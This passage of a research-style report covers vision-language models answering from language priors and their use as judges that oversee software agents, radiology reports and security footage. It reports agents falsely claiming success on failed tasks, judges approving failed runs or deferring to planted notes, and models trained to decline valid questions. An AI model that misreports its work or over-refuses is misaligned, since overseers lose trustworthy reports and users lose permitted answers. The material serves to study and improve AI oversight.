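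Over 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate on black and wrong pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, it fell from 74% to 0.4% on black pictures but only from 38% to 24% on wrong pictures from the same field. The model also declined to answer about valid pictures 14.8% of the time, up from 2.6%, and this rate ranged from 3.5 to 25% depending on the random seed. In the worst case, one run of InternVL3-8B declined 44% of valid questions, and its accuracy dropped from 53% to 36%.

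To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets, this time without the connector stage:

| Training examples | Mirages, black | Mirages, same field | Mirages, other field | Declines valid pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right pictures only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and black pictures | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
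| Right pictures and unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of picture | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

The third row shows why testing a model only with blank pictures is not enough. That model has learned to recognise black rectangles, so it passes the blank-picture test perfectly, but it answers questions about the wrong picture far more often than the original did. Any developer's training on missing inputs could have a similar result. OpenAI's results improved sharply with GPT-5 and then got worse, which suggests that such training also needs rechecking with each new model.

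Software can catch a missing picture without retraining the model. *Detect Before You Leap* describes a pipeline that substitutes an all-black picture whenever an upload fails, then triggers a refusal if a simple check finds that the pixels hardly vary. The pipeline thus treats missing and blank pictures as one case. Wrong pictures need a check that takes the question into account. The simplest option is to instruct the model to abstain, but in tests by Ahmed and colleagues this made Qwen2.5-VL-7B decline 38% of valid questions. One of their trained versions declined 29% and had a slightly lower mirage rate.

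### When the prior was right

Leng and colleagues describe language priors as generally useful. If a model is asked the color of a banana in a blurred photograph, knowing that most bananas are yellow is a good reason to answer "yellow", and a remedy that suppresses this knowledge can make the model worse.

Probability theory shows how contrastive decoding can do this. If a model weighs everything correctly, its probability for a word is proportional to the prior multiplied by the strength of the picture's evidence, L. Dividing by the probability without the picture leaves L alone, so contrastive decoding gives:

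new probability ∝ prior × L^(1 + α)

Contrastive decoding keeps the prior, but with α = 1 it counts the picture's evidence twice. Suppose 95% of bananas are yellow and 5% green, and a blurred picture favours green by six to one. The correct probability of green is 24%. Contrastive decoding raises it to 65%, so the model reports a green banana even though yellow is about three times as likely. If a sharp picture favours green by a thousand to one, the model reports green with or without contrastive decoding. Counting the evidence twice is correct only if the model originally gave the picture half the weight it should have.

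Training can overshoot in the same way. A model that has learned from many altered pictures may report a fifth leg whenever a dog's tail hangs low. It is harder to judge a model that declines to answer more often. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid pictures, one trained model's rate of declining to answer rose from 29% to 63%. Declining is sensible if the blur hides the answer, but unnecessary if the question is about something large enough to make out.

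### An acceptance test

A fix for over-reliance on the prior should pass three tests, each comparing the model before and after on questions that played no part in building the fix:

1. With the real picture, accuracy should rise on the cases the fix is meant for, such as recoloured objects. Scoring in pairs prevents a model from passing by always choosing the unusual answer.
2. With a blank or mismatched picture, accuracy on the original questions should not rise. If it does, the fix has improved the guessing. The steering edit that helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B with "above" and "below" fails here, since it helped almost as much with a grey picture. For a model trained to decline, the rate of declining should rise for both substitutes.
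3. On ordinary pictures, including blurred and poorly lit ones, accuracy should not fall, and neither should the share of questions the model answers.

It is useful to compare a fix with a sham version of it. The sham could be adding a constant to the score for "yes" instead of using contrastive decoding, or giving random attention heads the same training as the few chosen ones. In one study, training random heads achieved most of the gain.

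Many fixes will pass the first test and narrowly fail the third. Whether to accept one of these depends on how often unusual pictures occur in use. Suppose a fix raises accuracy by 17 points on altered pictures and lowers it by 3.5 on ordinary ones. It reduces total errors only if more than about 17% of the pictures are unusual, because 0.17 × 17 roughly equals 0.83 × 3.5. Few photo collections come close to that share. A hospital might still accept the fix if missing a rare finding does far more harm than a false alarm, but it should first measure both error rates on its own images.

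## Using these tests when a model's descriptions serve oversight

A vision-language model can review images that nobody has time to inspect. It can judge from screenshots whether a software agent (an AI system that operates a computer or phone) finished its task, draft a report on an X-ray, or review security footage. People often act on the model's description without opening the image, so they may base a decision on a detail that came from the language prior.

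### Judging software agents from screenshots

*FocusMem* (2026) describes a common design in which the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the task, the agent's final answer and the last five screenshots, then decides whether the agent succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues tested 30 judges (six designs, each with five models) on 931 phone-agent runs that people had labelled. The judges were wrong on 9 to 24% of the runs. Some runs were hard for people too, since pairs of annotators agreed only 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

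For oversight, the most important errors are false approvals, where the judge passes a failed run. A screenshot judge tested in *VeriCUA* (2026) passed 15.4% of failed runs on phone tasks, 27.9% on desktop tasks and 24.8% on tasks in scientific software. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 1,300 web and desktop runs, shown as sequences of screenshots and actions. GPT-5 passed 22% of the failed runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning passed 45%. If half of 1,000 runs failed, a judge with GPT-5's error rates would pass 430 of the 500 successful runs and 110 of the 500 failed ones, so about one in five of its approvals would be wrong.

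Andrade and colleagues call this tendency "agreement bias". In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It put the first search result in the cart without sorting by price or checking out, and the judge passed the run. In another, the judge accepted an answer that nothing in the run supported. The judges did not receive the agent's own explanations, so persuasive text can't account for these errors. Poor vision may account for some of them, because the researchers trace many of the errors that remained after their remedy to how models combine vision and language.

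A screen can also appear to show success when the task has failed. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reports false approvals when the history suggests that an action worked but another window hides the result. In the phone study, judges built on two different models shared the weakness of accepting a screen that resembled success without checking the answer on it.

*BrowserArena* (2025) reports a test close to the missing-image test, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o compared two agents' attempts at a task and chose the better one or declared a tie. It matched people's choices 79% of the time with only the text record of each attempt, 68% with both the text and screen recordings, and 48% with only the recordings. Its stated confidence was higher with the recordings alone. The test used only 25 tasks and an old model, but it shows how a judge can agree well with people while getting little from the recordings.

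In *EVIDENT* (2026), people and model judges rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task. They disagreed more often about whether the agent had seen the necessary evidence and whether its final claim was based on that evidence, particularly when the evidence was visual.

Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards when they train agents, so a judge's errors can affect what the agent learns. Wang and colleagues' phone agent had a best success rate of 54.6% on the easier tasks when trained with a rule-based checker, compared with 39.9 to 45.4% when trained with three model judges.

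Better design may help a great deal. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a redesigned judge with almost no false approvals, compared with at least 45% and 22% for two older designs. Giving the older designs the new judge's language model helped only a little. But in the phone study, elaborate designs did not consistently beat a simple one that sampled screenshots evenly, so an operator needs to test any new design on their own tasks.

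### X-ray reports and security footage

Radiologists often compare a scan with earlier ones and write that a finding is "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes how models trained on such reports without the earlier scans learn to write these comparisons anyway, even for patients who have never had a scan before. A single X-ray cannot show whether a finding has changed, so in these cases the comparison must come from the language prior.

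Models also leave out serious findings. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) compares five models' reports on emergency patients with radiologists' reports. In one case, Lingshu did not mention a large pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) that the other models described correctly. In another, every reader called the X-ray normal, but a CT scan revealed subtle abnormalities in both lungs. Comparing reports would have exposed the first error but not the second, which took a different kind of scan to find.

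Models tend to miss unusual events in security footage. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a "strong normality bias", in which models often fail to recognise a crime and describe it in milder terms. The paper attributes this partly to training data that contain far more ordinary scenes than crimes. It proposes a dialogue in which one model describes the video and a second asks follow-up questions to find anything abnormal. These questions could themselves suggest a crime, so the method also needs testing on ordinary footage.

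### Why the prior does more harm in oversight

A reviewer often reads the agent's account, or someone else's opinion of it, before looking at the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges that could run code, query databases and open files a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had gotten right without the note. In 67 to 75% of these reversals by two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These tasks involved no screenshots, but a judge that trusts a note over a database it has just queried may well trust one over an unclear picture too. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges' verdicts can change with an agent's written reasoning even when the screenshots stay the same.

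Agents often describe failures as successes. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs and found that the agent claimed success in 36% of them, for example by announcing a refund that did not appear in the database. Judges reading the transcripts treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. Hiding that message raised the best judge's AUROC for distinguishing false successes from real ones from 0.58 to 0.64, which is still poor.

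A model that writes only the most probable description can leave out evidence of rare events. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows a theft, and what the model detects in a particular clip is 200 times as likely during a theft as otherwise. The probability of theft is then about 17%, which is a good reason for a guard to look, even though "a customer is browsing" remains the likelier description. Overall accuracy can hide this failure, because a model that labels every clip normal would be 99.9% accurate and catch no thefts. Asking the model to list less likely explanations, or to estimate the chance of a theft, would preserve some of the missing information.

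A failed upload can also produce a report that looks ordinary. The invented diagnoses in Asadi and colleagues' medical tests tended to be diseases, which a doctor would at least investigate. But a prompt for a routine report in a fixed format could produce normal findings, and a doctor has little reason to recheck those.

### How reliable current models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Some questions have pictures and others are text only, and they come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73%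 of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text.

These error rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. But for a judge that reads thousands of similar screens, the consistency figure is more relevant than the single-try score.

The two figures also suggest that errors cluster on particular questions. This assumes that a family passes only if the model answers each of its four variants correctly all four times. If 3% of answers were wrong at random, only about 61% of families would pass (0.97¹⁶). The actual pass rate is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. Asking the same model the same question again will therefore miss many of its errors.

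### Five steps, in order

An operator can combine the earlier tests into a routine. None of the steps needs access to a model's internal states.

| Step | Extra cost for 1,000 descriptions |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the input arrived | A short script |
| Describe the image before reading any claim about it | 1,000 model calls |
| Repeat 50 cases with mismatched images | 100 more descriptions |
| Insert 60 altered images and their originals | 120 more descriptions, plus the work of making and checking the images |
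| Send disagreements to a person or a different kind of detector | Mostly staff time |

A script should check that the image file opens, that its pixels vary, and that its identifier matches the right patient, camera or agent run. The identifier check is needed because another patient's X-ray would pass the first two. The script can also flag words that imply a comparison, such as "unchanged", when the patient has no earlier scans.

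For agent runs, the script should confirm that the judge received the screenshots it needs. *RMSWeb* (2026) describes a judge that kept only a limited number of screenshots and rejected some successful runs because the evidence was in screenshots it hadn't kept. Sending every screenshot can reduce accuracy if the operator has to shrink them. At about the same cost, a GPT-5-mini judge in the phone study was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly detailed screenshots and 86.6% with 192 very small ones.

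Next, the model describes the image before it sees any claim about the contents. An operator might ask "What items and prices does this cart show?" and save the answer. A second call, in a new conversation, compares that answer with the agent's claim. The question should ask specifically about the relevant details, because a general description might leave them out, but it shouldn't suggest the answer. If the model has to see a claim, the operator should present it as something to check. Brown and colleagues found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that a run contained a certain error influenced its judgement far more than asking it to look for that error.

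Andrade and colleagues tested a similar separation. Their judge first received only the task and the opening screenshot, and described what success would look like. It then judged the whole run against that description.

| Model | Failed runs caught | Successful runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% |
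| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% → 54% | 92% → 89% |

This two-step method deliberately uses the model's prior, but only to set a standard before the model sees what the agent did. Writing the standard and the verdict in one step worked less well, because the models fitted the standard to the run. When a judge supervised a web agent as it worked, an ordinary judge raised total token use to 1.5 times that of the agent alone, and the two-step judge raised it to 2.2 times. Part of the increase probably came from the agent's extra attempts after a rejection.

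The third step measures how much the descriptions depend on the images by swapping the images in a sample of cases. A judge could receive one agent's claim of success with screenshots from a failed attempt at the same task. A radiology model could receive an X-ray from a patient with a different condition. The correct report for the substitute must differ from the correct report for the original, so swapping one normal X-ray for another wouldn't work. The operator also runs the original images a second time to measure how often reports change by chance, so 50 cases require 100 more descriptions. If 10 of the 50 reports stay the same after the swap, the true rate of unchanged reports is probably between 11 and 33%. That is enough to reveal a serious fault in the system, but it doesn't identify which ordinary reports are wrong. Test reports must stay out of patients' records.

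Known counterfactual cases, such as screenshots with an altered delivery date or footage of a staged theft, then show how often the system misses the events that matter. For radiology, past X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis are safer than edited ones. The unaltered originals, or matching normal cases, show how often it raises false alarms. If the system catches 48 of 60 altered cases, its true catch rate for such cases is probably between 68% and 88%. It may do worse on real events, because editing leaves traces and actors may make a theft too obvious.

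Finally, disagreements go to a person or to a detector that works differently. For software agents, it is often best to inspect the application itself. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model that judged screenshots matched human judgments on 95 of 120 tasks. A program that read the application's exact state matched them on 113, but someone has to write such a program for each kind of task.

VeriCUA writes its checks after inspecting the application and can leave a run undecided. It wrongly passed 7.7% of failed runs on phone tasks and 13.9% on desktop tasks, about half the screenshot judge's rates. Some of that improvement comes from counting undecided runs as failures. VeriCUA decided 82% of the phone runs and 78% of the desktop runs. A person would have to review the rest, about 200 of every 1,000 runs.

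*Cerberus* (2025) reports that two conventional video models each processed ten frames in under half a second, using less than 1.2 gigabytes of memory. Models like these use little enough time and memory to run on all of a camera's footage, but they recognise only the kinds of object or action they were trained on.

An operator with access to a model's internal states has more ways to investigate the remaining cases. Someone running a downloadable model could train a probe for one important property, such as whether a dialogue box contains an error message. They could also use an activation verbaliser to find other possible explanations, but only with the controls that such tools need.

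### What the flags are worth

Suppose 50 of 1,000 descriptions contain something the image doesn't support, and a check catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the other 950. The check flags 40 descriptions correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are right. It also misses 10 unsupported descriptions.

Reviewing only the flagged descriptions can still be worthwhile. At three minutes each, a person would need just under seven hours, compared with 50 hours to review every description. The 865 unflagged descriptions would include the 10 unsupported ones that the check missed, an error rate of about 1.2% instead of 5%. But a flag is less likely to be right when errors are rarer. If only 5 descriptions in 1,000 were unsupported, the same check would raise about 104 flags, and only 4 would be right.

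In Advani's customer-service data, for example, about 7% of the apparent successes were false (616, compared with 8,146 real ones). When a simple classifier based on words and word pairs flagged the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were right. With the same number of flags, the best language-model judge found 13%, and 58% of its flags were right. An operator who looks only at the share of flags that were right would rate the judge slightly higher, although it missed most of the false successes.

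The classifier took about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds, but the classifier depends heavily on the vocabulary of its training data. Its AUROC was 0.83 on new tasks from domains in its training data, and 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa.

### When a second check helps

An operator can combine two checks by flagging a description if it fails either one, which catches more errors, or only if it fails both, which reduces false alarms. The table assumes that each check, used alone, catches 80% of the 50 unsupported descriptions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. "Independent" means that among supported descriptions, and separately among unsupported ones, an error by one check doesn't change the chance of an error by the other.

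| Checks | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Either of two, independent errors | 48 | 2 | about 180 | 21% |
| Both of two, independent errors | 32 | 18 | about 10 | 77% |
| Two with identical errors | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |

If the errors are identical, the second check doubles the work without catching any more errors. Real pairs fall in between, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that two models can come close to the identical errors in the last row on hard cases. They looked for runs that at least four of five judge designs got wrong. These included 18 false approvals with GPT-5-mini and 71 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 17 runs were in both groups. If the errors had been independent, only about three of the 439 failed runs would be expected in both (18 × 71 ÷ 439).

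Wang and colleagues consider the shared cases ambiguous, so some may not be errors by the models. Even so, a Qwen judge would have been little help in catching GPT-5-mini's most persistent false approvals. GPT-5-mini would have been more useful as a check on Qwen, because 54 of Qwen's 71 most persistent false approvals were not among GPT-5-mini's.

Models can share errors because they learned from similar data or have components in common. For example, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL copied false counts partly through the same attention heads. A probe on a judge's vision encoder is also only partly independent of the judge, because neither has access to details the encoder lost.

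Taking a vote among several answers from one model helps even less. Andrade and colleagues found that taking the majority of eight answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of failed web runs it caught from 47% to 48%. A different model may do better, but its overall error rate is not enough to tell. In *MobileGym* (2026), Qwen3.6-Plus misjudged 12 of 118 phone runs that were not obvious failures. GPT-5.4 had the same error rate on the saved runs, but its errors were split differently between the two agents, so the two judges did not make exactly the same mistakes.

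Adding a different kind of detector may not help much. When Advani combined the word-based classifier with the best judge, AUROC rose only from 0.834 to 0.855, probably because the judge was too weak to contribute more.

Operators can use the known counterfactual cases to measure whether the two checks fail independently. They compare the second check's catch rate on the cases that the first check missed with its catch rate on all the altered cases. If those rates are 20% and 80%, flagging any description that fails either check would reduce the 10 misses in the example to 8, whereas independent checks would reduce them to 2. With 60 altered cases and an 80% catch rate, the first check leaves only 12 misses to test, so a reliable comparison needs several hundred cases.
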